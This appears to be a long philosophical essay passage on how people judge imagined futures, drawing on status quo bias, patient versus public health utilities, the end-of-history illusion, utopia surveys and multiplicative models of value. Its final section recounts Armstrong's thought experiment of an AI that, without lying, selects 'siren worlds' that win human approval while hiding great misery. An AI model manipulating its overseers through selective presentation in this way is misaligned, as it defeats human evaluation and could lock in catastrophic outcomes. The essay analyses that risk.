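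Jacob Nebel goes further in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), arguing that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. On some theories, a person's preferences are rational if they fit together and survive her own reflection. A lasting preference for what already exists can meet these conditions just as a preference for novelty can. On other theories, rational preferences must respond to reasons that don't depend on what the person wants, and a conservatism like Cohen's may provide such a reason. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference, so they can accept that some preferences for the status quo are appropriate while disagreeing with Nebel about how many are.

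These arguments justify hardly any of the laboratory results. An investor has no reason to cherish a moderate-risk portfolio, and nothing of value is lost when an imaginary commissioner changes last year's water allocation. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give a harder example. The West German government had to move a small town to make way for a mine and offered the residents many plans for a new one. They chose a winding layout very like that of the old town, which had grown up over centuries without a plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suspected status quo bias. Cohen's argument doesn't clearly justify the choice, because the old town was going to disappear anyway and the new one could only be a copy. But the familiar streets may have helped the residents keep their shared way of life, which still existed.

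Cohen's argument gives little support to a panellist who rejects 300-year lives, since living longer need not destroy anything valuable. It gives more support to one who rejects a world without families. Everyone in today's families will be dead by 2300 whichever future comes about, so she can't be protecting particular parents and children. But she may be protecting a practice that has lasted for thousands of years, if Cohen's argument covers practices. She could then refuse to give it up for slightly happier children, but she would need a much stronger reason if group households in the forecast had almost ended child abuse.

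Nebel's argument about coherence could excuse a wider range of rejections, including some based only on a deep attachment to the familiar. If the standard is the evaluator's informed present values, such an attachment helps make her verdict correct. It counts for less if the question is whether the future is good regardless of anyone's values. The people of 2300 could cite the same arguments to defend their group households against a proposal to bring back the family. Both they and the panel could reasonably want to keep what they have, so a rejection that Cohen or Nebel would excuse need not be evidence that the future is bad.

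## Judging a way of life from outside and from inside

Nobody has lived in both our world and the world of 2300, so nobody can compare them from experience. But many people have entered a way of life they once knew only from outside. A woman with healthy kidneys may think life on dialysis would be miserable, and may be on dialysis herself ten years later. Health researchers have compared these outside and inside views since the 1970s, because health services need a numerical rating of how good or bad each condition is to live with.

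Economists rate a state of health with a number called a utility, which is 1 for perfect health and 0 for a state as bad as death. In *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (1978), Sackett and Torrance asked a random sample of the public to value health conditions from written descriptions. The answers varied with the respondent's own health, and even with the label the description gave the condition. Patients on dialysis, whose blood a machine filters because their kidneys have failed, rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39.

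In *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990) asked five groups to value life with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Two groups had survived rectal cancer, one with a colostomy and one with radiotherapy instead. The others were specialist doctors and two groups of healthy people. One method was the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living with the condition for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability *p* and death otherwise. If she finds the two equally attractive when *p* is 0.9, her utility for the condition is 0.9.

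Patients with colostomies generally gave higher values than patients who had the same cancer but no colostomy, so having had the cancer did not give people the insiders' view. The doctors also gave higher values. Few of them can have had a colostomy, but they had presumably watched many patients live with one, which suggests that an outsider can learn something from other people's experience. This doesn't always work, since health professionals gave lower values than patients did in the studies that *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation of colorectal cancer* compares.

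More recent work suggests that the gap depends on how bad the condition is. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease health states* reports answers from about 200 people with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and 221 members of the public. Both groups said how much of their remaining life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who would trade ten years with Crohn's for eight healthy years gives life with the disease a utility of 0.8.

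| Crohn's disease | Patients | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| **Mild, with fistulas** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Severe** | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| **Severe, with fistulas** | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Patients and the public agree about mild disease but disagree about severe disease, partly because some people refused to give up any remaining life for better health. For severe disease without fistulas, 30% of patients refused, compared with 10% of the public. Some of those patients may have valued every remaining year, however ill they were.

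The results also depend on whether patients are judging their own lives. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia Health States* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to imaginary conditions. When patients rated their own health and the public had to imagine it, patients gave higher values. The Crohn's patients don't quite fit this pattern, because they gave higher values to severe conditions that researchers described to them. Still, living with the particular condition seems to matter more than being a patient in general.

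### A week of moods on dialysis

A patient who rates her life at 0.56 might be making it sound better than it feels. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, therefore measured moods as they happened. They recruited 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, usually once in each 90-minute period of the day. Each beep prompted them to rate their mood just beforehand, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered about 39 times each and healthy participants about 43.

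At the end of the week, both groups read a description of life on dialysis and estimated the moods they would have if they lived that way. The patients also estimated how they would feel if their kidneys had never failed.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured during the week** | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| **Recalled at the end of the week** | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **Imagined on dialysis** | 0.63 | −0.38 |
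| **Imagined with no history of kidney disease** | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected to feel bad on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients felt good on average. At the end of the study, the healthy group rated their own typical mood at 0.67, so they thought dialysis would lower it by about 1.05 points. The measured difference between the groups was 0.13, which is small enough to be chance. Because the study had so few participants, the true difference could be as large as about 0.3, still less than a third of what healthy people predicted.

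The description doesn't seem to have misled anyone. Patients who imagined living the life it described estimated their mood at 0.63, close to the 0.61 they reported for their own typical week. The description was a forecast that patients recognised as their own life, but outsiders who read it still wrongly predicted a negative average mood.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and cheerful patients might have been more willing. To check, Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to many of those who had declined. The decliners' average mood was about the same, at 0.74. But the study could not include patients who had died or stopped treatment, so the results describe only people still living on dialysis.

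The patients also made a mistake. They thought they would be much happier if they had never been ill, but their guess of 1.16 was well above the 0.83 of healthy people. Most of the patients had presumably been healthy once, so even people who have lived both lives can apparently misjudge the difference. Someone who visited 2300 and came home might not be an ideal judge either.

### Three explanations for the gap

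One explanation is that people who imagine a different life attend only to what would differ. A healthy person who thinks about dialysis pictures the needles, the diet and three sessions a week beside a machine. She forgets that she would still have breakfast, watch television and argue with her sister. Psychologists call this a focusing illusion, and a forecast that listed only the ways 2300 differs from today could cause one. But Riis and colleagues think this illusion is a less plausible explanation of the health findings, and cite *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions* (Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2001) as evidence against it.

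Healthy people may also underestimate adaptation, the way moods recover after a change for the worse. Riis and colleagues favour this explanation. They asked 42 of the 49 healthy participants to imagine having already been on dialysis for at least a year, which should have encouraged them to think about life after the first shock. These participants still predicted an average mood of −0.35. Just telling evaluators that people have lived in group households for generations may therefore not help much.

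Because dialysis patients' moods were close to normal, Riis and colleagues inferred that the patients had adapted. They did not observe anyone adapting. All the patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, and those who had been on it for years were no happier than the rest. The inference is reasonable, but a before-and-after comparison would be better evidence.

The gap may instead come from how patients use the rating scale. Someone who has been very ill might call a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Measuring moods as they occur doesn't solve this problem, because the patient still has to choose a label for each one. Loewenstein, Smith and colleagues tested for it by asking people with and without lung disease or diabetes to rate and rank a varied list of misfortunes. If patients just used higher numbers for everything, they would rate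 their own disease higher than healthy people do but rank it in the same place. They concluded that a change of scale did not explain the gap. Riis and colleagues add that in earlier work the gap grew when they defined the points on the scale more precisely, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

*Misimagining the unimaginable* (2005) concludes, however, that patients misreport their wellbeing to some extent and that healthy people also mispredict it. Healthy people misremember their own moods too. In the dialysis study, they recalled their mood that week as 0.60 when it had been 0.83. People who underrate their own lives may also underrate other people's.

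Many studies had patients judge their own lives while healthy people judged someone else's. *What Would It Be Like for Me and for You?* (2009) warns that this mixes up the effect of having a condition with the effect of judging it from the first person. This difference in perspective doesn't explain the healthy people's error in the dialysis study, because they imagined themselves as the patient.

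Underestimated adaptation is the best supported of the three explanations, at least for dialysis. This is a factual mistake, like Fred's when he picks the wrong box, and an evaluator could correct it if she knew how the inhabitants felt. She might still reject their life. Riis and colleagues point out that people also care about meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with mood. A panellist can accept that merged people are cheerful and still think they have lost something more important.

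### Whether people expect their own values to change

An evaluator who would come to like a strange life might not realise how much she would change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) reported in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages think they have changed a lot in the past ten years and will change much less in the next ten. More than 19,000 people took part, most of them through the website of a French television programme.

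In one of the studies, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds' predictions and 40-year-olds' memories covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. Studies of personality and of tastes in food, music and holidays gave similar results. In another study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a concert this week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

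The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a serious flaw in the method. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) illustrates it with a man who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion. He expects his score to change by about 15 points over the next decade but doesn't know in which direction. His best single prediction is the average of 35 and 65, which is 50, so he appears to predict no change. Looking back ten years later, he will report a change of 15 points.

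Let *c* be his present score and *X* his future score. His predicted change is |*c* − E(*X*)|, the distance from his present score to the average of his possible future scores. The change he later remembers is the distance he actually moved, which averages E|*c* − *X*|. The predicted change is never larger than this average and is usually smaller, so someone who predicts perfectly will seem to have the illusion.

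Berreby applies the objection to the questions about tastes. Suppose each of a woman's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. For each one, "the same" is the best answer, so she predicts no changes. Yet she should expect two changes on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person, or would change, and the difference between reported and predicted change remained. This question avoids Ellenberg's objection, but it is vague and still relies on memory. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complains that nobody had followed the same people to see whether their predictions came true. He also notes that the researchers addressed neither problem in the study of values, the study that matters most for evaluators.

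A long-running American survey does follow the same people, but it asks them about life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used it to compare 2,390 adults' predictions for ten years ahead with their ratings nine years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 36% had predicted too little change, 26% too much, and 38% the right amount. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that the average size of the changes was still larger than predicted. They compared satisfaction to the lifts in a skyscraper, which are always moving even though their average height hardly varies.

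Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, confirmed the averages, with a predicted change of 0.82 points and an actual change of 0.97, but argued that the direction of change also matters. People in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, and those over seventy expected too much decline.

Ellenberg's objection applies here too, because even perfect predictors would show a gap between predicted and actual change. Random variation in answers widens that gap, since two ratings given nine years apart will often differ by a point even if the person hasn't changed. The evidence for the illusion is therefore weak, and weakest for values. An evaluator might still be wrong to treat her present values as final, but these studies don't show that most people do.

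### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a deeper difficulty in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences are the only way to learn what something is like, such as seeing for the first time after being blind from birth. Some also change what a person cares about most. Paul thinks that having a child can do both, and that becoming a vampire would too. In her vampire example, all your friends have become vampires, and they tell you that it is wonderful but that a human can't understand what it is like.

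The usual way to make a risky choice is to list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. Paul argues that you can't do this for becoming a vampire. You may know the probabilities, but you don't know how much you would value being a vampire because you don't know what it is like. You also have to choose between your current values and the ones you would have as a vampire. If drinking blood is worth −50 to you now and would be worth +80 afterwards, the method doesn't settle which number to use.

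Merging with four or five friends would be a transformative experience if anything is. Living to 300 might be one too, but an evaluator could at least begin by imagining a healthy life of 90 years. Paul suggests that people facing such choices can decide by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This doesn't help the panel much, because the people who make the discovery will be strangers to the panelists.

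Other philosophers have replied that a person can rely on testimony and statistics where she can't rely on imagination. She treats the value of the outcome as one more thing she is uncertain about. If 75 of every hundred people like her who had children found it worth 20 points and 25 found it worth −10, the expected value for her is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 10, or 12.5 points. She can calculate this without imagining parenthood. The dialysis study supports this reply, because a healthy person who knew the patients' average mood of 0.70 would have made a far better prediction than the participants who relied on imagination.

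Paul objects that someone who relies on statistics about other people to choose a new way of life is no longer making a central personal choice for herself. That seems less worrying for a panel, whose members are choosing for others. A more serious problem is that statistics remove ignorance about the new life but don't settle which values to judge it by. If every vampire recommends being a vampire, the reason may only be that becoming one changed what they like.

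No one has merged with their friends yet, so the panel has no testimony about what it is like and no statistics on what share of people were glad they did it. An accurate forecast might state what people in 2300 will say about their lives, which would correct a panellist who assumed they were miserable. But most of those people would never have known anything like our world, whereas people who give testimony in ordinary cases often remember both lives, as a mother remembers having no children. People who grew up in communes could tell the panel something about group households, though only about those in a society where most children live with their parents.

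### Asking patients or the public

Health services can't avoid choosing an evaluator. To compare treatments, many of them count quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life multiplied by the utility of the person's health. The two dialysis figures from 1978 show how much the choice could matter:

| Ten years of life | Using patients' 0.56 | Using the public's 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept alive on dialysis instead of dying** | 5.6 years gained | 3.9 years gained |
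| **In full health instead of on dialysis** | 4.4 years gained | 6.1 years gained |

Keeping people alive on dialysis looks more worthwhile when judged by patients' values, and preventing or curing kidney disease looks more worthwhile when judged by the public's, so neither set of values always favours patients. If insiders say their life is good, that is a reason to preserve it and also a reason to spend less on changing it.

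According to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences between patient and general public utility values?*, the agencies that assess treatments in Britain and the Netherlands recommend using the public's values, while one in Sweden prefers patients'. Those who favor the public's values argue that members of the public usually pay for the service. Others favor patients' values because the service exists to improve patients' health and patients know what their health is like.

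*Whom should we ask?*, a review of the published arguments, lists several reasons to distrust patients' judgments of their own lives. Patients may have adapted to their illness, or may find it hard to admit how bad it is. Some writers compare them to a happy slave, an extreme case of adaptive preference, who has real interests in freedom even if he prefers slavery. On this objection, patients report their feelings correctly, but those feelings don't settle how good their lives are.

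*Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes may lead to suboptimal medical decisions* explains the usual compromise, in which patients describe their health and the public says how much each described state is worth. Most national guidelines require the public's values for reasons of democratic legitimacy. A panel that reads an accurate forecast works in a similar way, since the forecast supplies the facts about life in that future and the panel supplies the values. Outsiders can still read a correct description and imagine the life wrongly, as happened in the dialysis study.

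The choice of outsiders also matters. *Health state valuations from the general public using the visual analogue scale* (Gudex, Dolan and colleagues, 1996) drew on 3,395 interviews with a representative sample of British adults. *The time trade-off method*, which reports on the same number of respondents, found that people's values for severe conditions appeared to depend on their age and sex, differences that twelve panellists could hardly represent.

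Health researchers can also separate two questions that a panel on the future can't. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation for a health state classification system* distinguishes whose values to use from whether people should value their own condition or an imaginary one. Patients can value both, and researchers have learned from them that the two tasks can give different answers. Today's evaluators can only value life in 2300 as an imaginary state, and only the people living then will be able to value it as their own. If the two groups disagree, nobody will be able to tell how much of the disagreement comes from their different values and how much from one group imagining a life that the other is living.

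The comparison with medicine also fails in another way. Any member of the public may one day need dialysis, so she has a personal reason to judge its value carefully, and she can talk to patients before she does. Few if any of today's evaluators will live in 2300, and they can't talk to anyone who will.

### From patients to whole societies

Dialysis changes one part of a patient's life while the society around her stays the same. She keeps her friends, her language and most of her habits, and these may allow her mood to recover. In a radically different future, many such supports could change at once. The finding that people adapt to dialysis is therefore limited evidence that they could adapt to a world without families. Riis and colleagues think people cannot adapt to some circumstances, though fewer than most of us suppose.

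On the other hand, most people in 2300 won't have to adapt, because they will have been born into that world. Unlike a man who loses his family, a child who grows up where nobody has a family has no earlier life to miss. This makes the inhabitants more likely to be content, but it also makes their contentment weaker evidence about what they lack. The patients could at least compare dialysis with a healthy life they remembered, even if they made the comparison badly.

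The health studies are also mostly about misfortunes, so they mainly explain why an outsider might reject a life that insiders find tolerable. But the dialysis patients also overestimated how happy perfect health would have made them. If people exaggerate the effects of pleasant changes too, a panel might approve a future for its long lives and excellent medicine, even if the inhabitants took both for granted and were no happier than we are.

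Evidence about how individuals change is an even weaker guide to how societies change. Jarrett asked whether people would underestimate future changes in human culture as well as in themselves, which Quoidbach and colleagues had not tested. New generations can transform a country's opinion even if nobody changes their mind, as they may have done with interracial marriage. A panellist who is sure she would never accept group households may be right, but her great-grandchildren may still accept them.

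## How people judge described futures, and why a bad one can win approval

In the dialysis study, healthy people imagined a change to one person's life while society stayed the same. A few psychologists have instead asked people to imagine a changed society, which is closer to the panel's task. In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) ran eight studies in which 595 people imagined the year 2050 after one change. In one study, the world had brought climate change under control. In others, abortion laws were looser, marijuana was legal, or a religious group had become more powerful.

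Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in matters such as crime, inequality, education and technology, in people's values, and in how competent, warm and moral people were. The researchers compared these ratings with what participants supported in the present, such as whether they would vote for a Muslim politician. People favoured a change if they thought it would make people warmer and more moral, a quality that Bain and colleagues call benevolence. This was the only expectation that predicted support consistently across the topics once the researchers had taken the others into account.

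This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. People may imagine that a 2050 with legal marijuana would be kind because they already support legalisation. Participants also learned only one fact about 2050 and had to imagine the rest, whereas a panel's forecast could include evidence of how people treat each other. Five of the eight studies concerned religious groups, where opinions about a group's character may matter more than usual.

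Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2020), in *Greens or space invaders*, came closer to showing people a forecast. They recruited 124 people online. About a third described an ordinary day in their own lives, and the rest read a short description of a future city. Some read about a green city with clean energy, protected habitats and just enough to share, so that nobody was poor. Others read about a high-tech city where everyone was wealthy and robots met almost every need.

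On a seven-point scale, readers gave the green city 5.02 on average and the high-tech city 4.50, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second study with 288 people, the green city scored clearly higher. Readers in the first study also imagined qualities that the descriptions didn't mention. They thought the green city would be warmer, happier, fairer and more peaceful than the high-tech one, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each reader liked the city. They expected less warmth in the high-tech city than in their own daily lives. The word "share" may have given the green city an advantage in these judgments, and with only one description of each kind of city, we can't separate the effect of the theme from that of the wording.

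A common belief about history may also have played a part. *More Than Idyll Speculation* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reviews research in which many people assume that societies become more competent as they modernise, but less warm and moral. This resembles the belief in moral decline that Mastroianni and Gilbert found. A panellist who holds it will expect the people of 2300 to be cold before she reads about them. If she judges a future by how benevolent its people are, as Bain's participants seemed to, she will lean towards rejecting most advanced societies. She might also readily approve of a terrible future if its inhabitants were affectionate.

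Liking a future is also different from wanting to work for it. In the first study of the two cities, people who liked the green city more were more likely to give part of a one-dollar bonus to an environmental charity. People who liked the high-tech city more were no more likely to give to any of the four charities on offer. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people expect technology to advance without their help. Bain's participants reported attitudes and intentions towards changes in the present, so their answers may partly reflect whether they saw any need to act, whereas a panel only has to say yes or no.

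*Greens or Space Invaders* summarises research by Hornsey and colleagues in which people in several countries said how much of various good things they would ideally have. For qualities such as health, freedom and happiness, their answers clustered around 70 to 80% of the maximum. If a panel thinks this way, making a described future better beyond a certain point will lose it votes, which may put forecasts of extreme abundance at a disadvantage.

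The verdict may also depend on who is asked. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, found that most participants across Australia, China, Britain and the United States imagined one of four kinds of ideal society: modern and green, primitive, futuristic or religious. Some kinds were more common in one country than another. A panel from a single country could therefore favour one kind of future for reasons that have little to do with how good it is.

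### Why described utopias sound unpleasant

Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, argues that descriptions of ideal societies tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. One of his examples is the novel *Walden Two*, whose characters work about four hours a day, choose their jobs and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and learning. He thought nearly every sentence in a summary of the novel described an improvement on present life, yet he pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

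He thinks utopias sound dull because people value overcoming difficulties, and many friendships depend on shared trouble or on jokes at somebody's expense. They sound homogeneous because a writer describing daily life has to choose one way of living, which most readers would not want. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily list, so an imagined world always seems to lack something.

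All three problems can affect an accurate forecast of a good future. The panel that read about 2300 learned that groups of about ten adults raise each child. If a few million people still raise children in couples, that statement is true as a generalisation but misleading. Accounts of five very different lives would correct this better than a longer account of a typical life, but they wouldn't help a panellist who objects to group households even when nobody has to join one.

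Karnofsky also tested descriptions of utopia on several hundred people recruited online. No complete utopia averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale, but he reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that some single features scored at least 4.5, including a world where nobody goes hungry and one without violent conflict. The best-scoring utopia emphasised freedom. In it, people could do whatever they wanted if they didn't interfere with others, everyone could afford whatever they wanted, and everyone felt fulfilled and had strong friendships. A utopia that relied on government did very badly, which surprised him because the participants were overwhelmingly on the political left.

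This was an informal survey. Karnofsky wrote some of the descriptions himself, so a low score may reflect how a world was described more than the world itself. The survey also used different texts to describe single features and complete utopias. The scores are consistent with people liking every part of a world but disliking the whole, but they don't prove it.

Karnofsky arranges possible utopias on a spectrum. At the conservative end is the present world without cancer, which almost nobody would object to but which inspires nobody. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure at all times, which many people would regard as a nightmare. In between is a world where nobody needs to work for food or medical care, and people devote themselves to science and to vastly more ambitious art and games. A "song" might be a simulation of fifty years of someone's life, including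 a marriage and a divorce, that ends as a band plays in a bar. People there still have careers, rivalries and disappointments. Karnofsky finds that removing most of the suffering and jealousy makes this world a little duller and stranger.

He prefers a world in which people start in a waiting room, choose among several such societies, and can return later to choose again. That option makes the description more abstract, and readers can imagine keeping whatever they like about their present lives.

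He also defends people who resist a very different world. Societies usually improve by small steps, and people can abandon a step that turns out badly. Someone who lived through the past 300 years one change at a time might end up comfortable with a result that would have horrified her at the beginning. The panel sees only the end. A history of how people got from today to 2300, including the experiments they gave up, would show the panel some of the steps in between. But people can also get used to something terrible in small steps, so a gradual history is only weak evidence that the end is good.

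The best-scoring utopia may have done well because it was vague. A devout farmer and an atheist musician could both approve of it while each imagined a world the other wouldn't want to live in. Such a vague description also leaves room for serious wrongs that its readers never think about.

### A catastrophe that admirers overlook

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a very similar world, which they call common-sense utopia, in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all extremely happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Most panels would presumably approve. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a world could still contain a moral catastrophe, by which they mean a very large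 loss of value, whether or not anybody is to blame.

Suppose the forecast truthfully adds that people own a trillion digital minds who enjoy their work, and that people switch each one off when its job is finished. A panellist sees that nobody suffers and raises no objection. But death may be bad in itself, and this world contains more of it than all of human history. Or perhaps the digital minds could have had far richer lives, and their owners never considered it.

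Giving these minds full rights, including votes, might not be safe either. They could multiply until they outnumbered humans and ran everything. If human values are specially important, nearly everything worthwhile might then disappear. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many of the choices ahead similarly have no option that all reasonable moral views would regard as safe.

Mistakes about what makes a life go well could be just as serious. Future engineers might create beings that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or projects. Their world has lost almost everything of value if those things matter in themselves. But if only experience matters, a world of striving artists and scientists wastes resources that could have produced far more happiness. Today the two views rarely conflict in practice, so an evaluator may never have needed to decide between them.

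The flaw a panel is least likely to notice in a future is that it is too small. On views that add up everyone's wellbeing, a galaxy full of good lives could contain billions of times as much value as a future confined to our solar system, but nobody in the smaller future would feel the loss. Other views hold that a larger population adds little value, so a panellist who ignores size hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

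People have overlooked wrongs on this scale before. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments or rigid ranks, and that even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. They also describe how the present looks from several moral positions. Opponents of abortion see over 70 million killings a year, many religious people see most of humanity following the wrong faith, and socialists see extreme inequality and alienated workers. These people can't all be right, but if any of them is, billions of others don't notice a catastrophe happening around them.

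Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a psychological reason why pleasant futures seem close to perfect. People often think their lives would be nearly ideal if they could get one more thing, then want something else once they have it. Evaluators may overrate common-sense utopia in the same way, because it would supply almost everything they now lack. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the comparison can mislead, since people who keep wanting more can at least tell that something is missing, whereas the inhabitants of a flawed utopia might be perfectly content, perhaps because their ancestors designed them to be.

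Whether approving common-sense utopia would be a false acceptance depends on the alternative. On most views, it would be a huge improvement on the present, even if it achieves only a small part of what is possible, so a panel choosing between the two should probably approve it. But approval could be a terrible mistake if it made this utopia permanent when a much better world was achievable.

### When one flaw ruins the whole

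Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a world's value may be more like the product of several factors than their sum, in which case one flaw could do great damage despite many successes. Suppose twenty factors matter, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, and each has a score from 0 to 1. In one future, nineteen score 0.95 and one that the panel overlooks scores 0.05.

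- The average is (19 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 20, or about 0.91.
- The product is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.02.

Suppose a described future scores 0.95 out of 1 on nineteen factors and 0.05 on a twentieth. An evaluator whose general impression works like an average will think this future is about 90% of the way to perfection. If its value is instead the product of the factors, it achieves about 2% of what is possible. Had the last factor also scored 0.95, the average would have been 0.95 and the product about 0.36. The one low score therefore reduces the average by less than 0.05 but divides the product by nineteen.

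Catching only some of the flaws may not help the panel much. If three factors score 0.05 and the other seventeen score 0.95, the product is about 0.00005. Correcting one of the three raises the product to about 0.001, and correcting two raises it to about 0.02. An evaluator could find most of a forecast's flaws, have them corrected, and still approve a world that has lost nearly all its value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider futures whose value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is ½⁵, or about 0.03, and one future in a thousand exceeds 0.48. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of about 0.034, which is 7% of 0.48. On this model, most futures that look good compared with their rivals are still very far from the best.

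But the product depends on how we count the factors. If health scores 0.95 and we split it into physical and mental health, each scoring 0.95, the product falls by 5% although nothing has changed. We could partly avoid this by using the geometric mean, which for twenty factors is the twentieth root of their product. It ranks futures with the same number of factors in the same order as the product does. In the main example, though, it equals 0.82.

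The choice between 0.02 and 0.82 matters because of how Moorhouse and MacAskill define value. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. If a world with perfect scores is the best feasible one, a future has a value of 0.02 when getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a 2% chance of the perfect world and a 98% chance of extinction. Someone who finds it absurd to say that gamble is as good as a happy world with one serious flaw has a reason to doubt the product.

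Their example of a person's wellbeing supports a weaker claim, that one bad factor can matter more than an average implies. They describe someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggest that this person's wellbeing may be closer to the median than to that of the luckiest people. That is plausible, but few people would say that chronic pain had removed 98% of the value of an otherwise excellent life.

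The factors may also be less independent than the model assumes. A society wise enough to get nineteen things right may be more likely to get the twentieth right. In the extreme case, one random number sets all five factors in the smaller model. The average product is then 1/6 instead of 1/32, more than five times as high.

A product of scores between 0 and 1 also can't fall below zero, so it can't represent a world worse than extinction. If the overlooked factor is the torture of a trillion minds, 0.02 is far too high. The model may therefore overstate the flaws of pleasant worlds and understate how bad cruel ones are. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it a toy model, and accept that an excellent future may be easy to reach on some moral views. Their argument for caution requires only the weaker claim that one flaw can outweigh many visible successes.

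### Choosing the future that looks best

A panel's errors do more damage if somebody has chosen the forecast because people are likely to approve it. Stuart Armstrong explained this danger in 2014 with a thought experiment about an AI that wants to cause harm. Its builders allow it only to design future worlds and honestly supply plans for creating them. People inspect each world and decide whether they want it. The AI controls only which worlds they see, so it looks for what Armstrong calls a siren world, one that people will find irresistible and that contains as much misery as possible.

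The AI can win approval for a bad future without lying. Any future is far too large for a person to examine completely, and people look closely at some parts and ignore others. A world that suits these habits can impress them wherever they look closely and still be dreadful in ways whose importance they don't grasp. Armstrong imagines studying such a world for days and feeling that he understands his own values better and better, as each doubt gives way to a new insight.

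He then removes the AI from the story. If siren worlds are possible, a broad enough search for the world people like best could find one without anybody intending harm. He also describes marketing worlds, which hide nothing in particular but whose every feature serves to win approval. For example, one ruler might govern happy people who do as they please, while another controls puppets that can display any feeling. If both rulers know how an inspector will measure happiness, the puppets will probably score higher, because the happy people will be busy with things other than showing their happiness.

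Even without a siren world, choosing the future that looks best leads to disappointment. Suppose a future's apparent value is its true value plus the evaluators' error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed across futures, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given apparent value. The best-looking of 1,000 futures will seem to be worth about 4.6 points on average, but its true value will average only 2.3.

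The choice is still a good one. A future picked at random is worth 0 on average, and the truly best of the 1,000 is worth about 3.2. So errors of this sort make people overrate the winner but don't usually make it bad. The more the errors vary, the larger their share of the winner's apparent value. If true value has standard deviation *s* and error has standard deviation *e*, that share is *e*²/(*s*² + *e*²), which is four fifths when errors vary twice as much as true value.

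Large errors change the result much more if they are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose evaluators also overrate ten of the 1,000 futures by an additional ten points each. One of these ten will almost always win, so the evaluators are in effect choosing among only ten futures, and the winner's true value falls to about 1.1. If they overrate just one future by ten points, that one nearly always wins, and its true value averages 0, the same as that of a future picked at random.

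In these examples, a badly overrated future is no worse than any other. A siren world is much worse. Suppose that one future in a thousand is a siren that looks better than everything else and has a true value of −50. All these numbers are invented, but they show how a wider search can become dangerous:

| Futures searched | Average true value without sirens | Chance of finding a siren | Average true value with sirens |
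|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.1% | −0.05 |
| **10** | 1.1 | 1% | 0.6 |
| **100** | 1.8 | 10% | −3.2 |
| **1,000** | 2.3 | 63% | −30.8 |

If some possible futures are sirens, meaning bad futures that people approve of when they are described, searching more widely helps at first but then does terrible harm, because people will choose even a single siren over all the good futures. Searching more widely always helps if there are no sirens.

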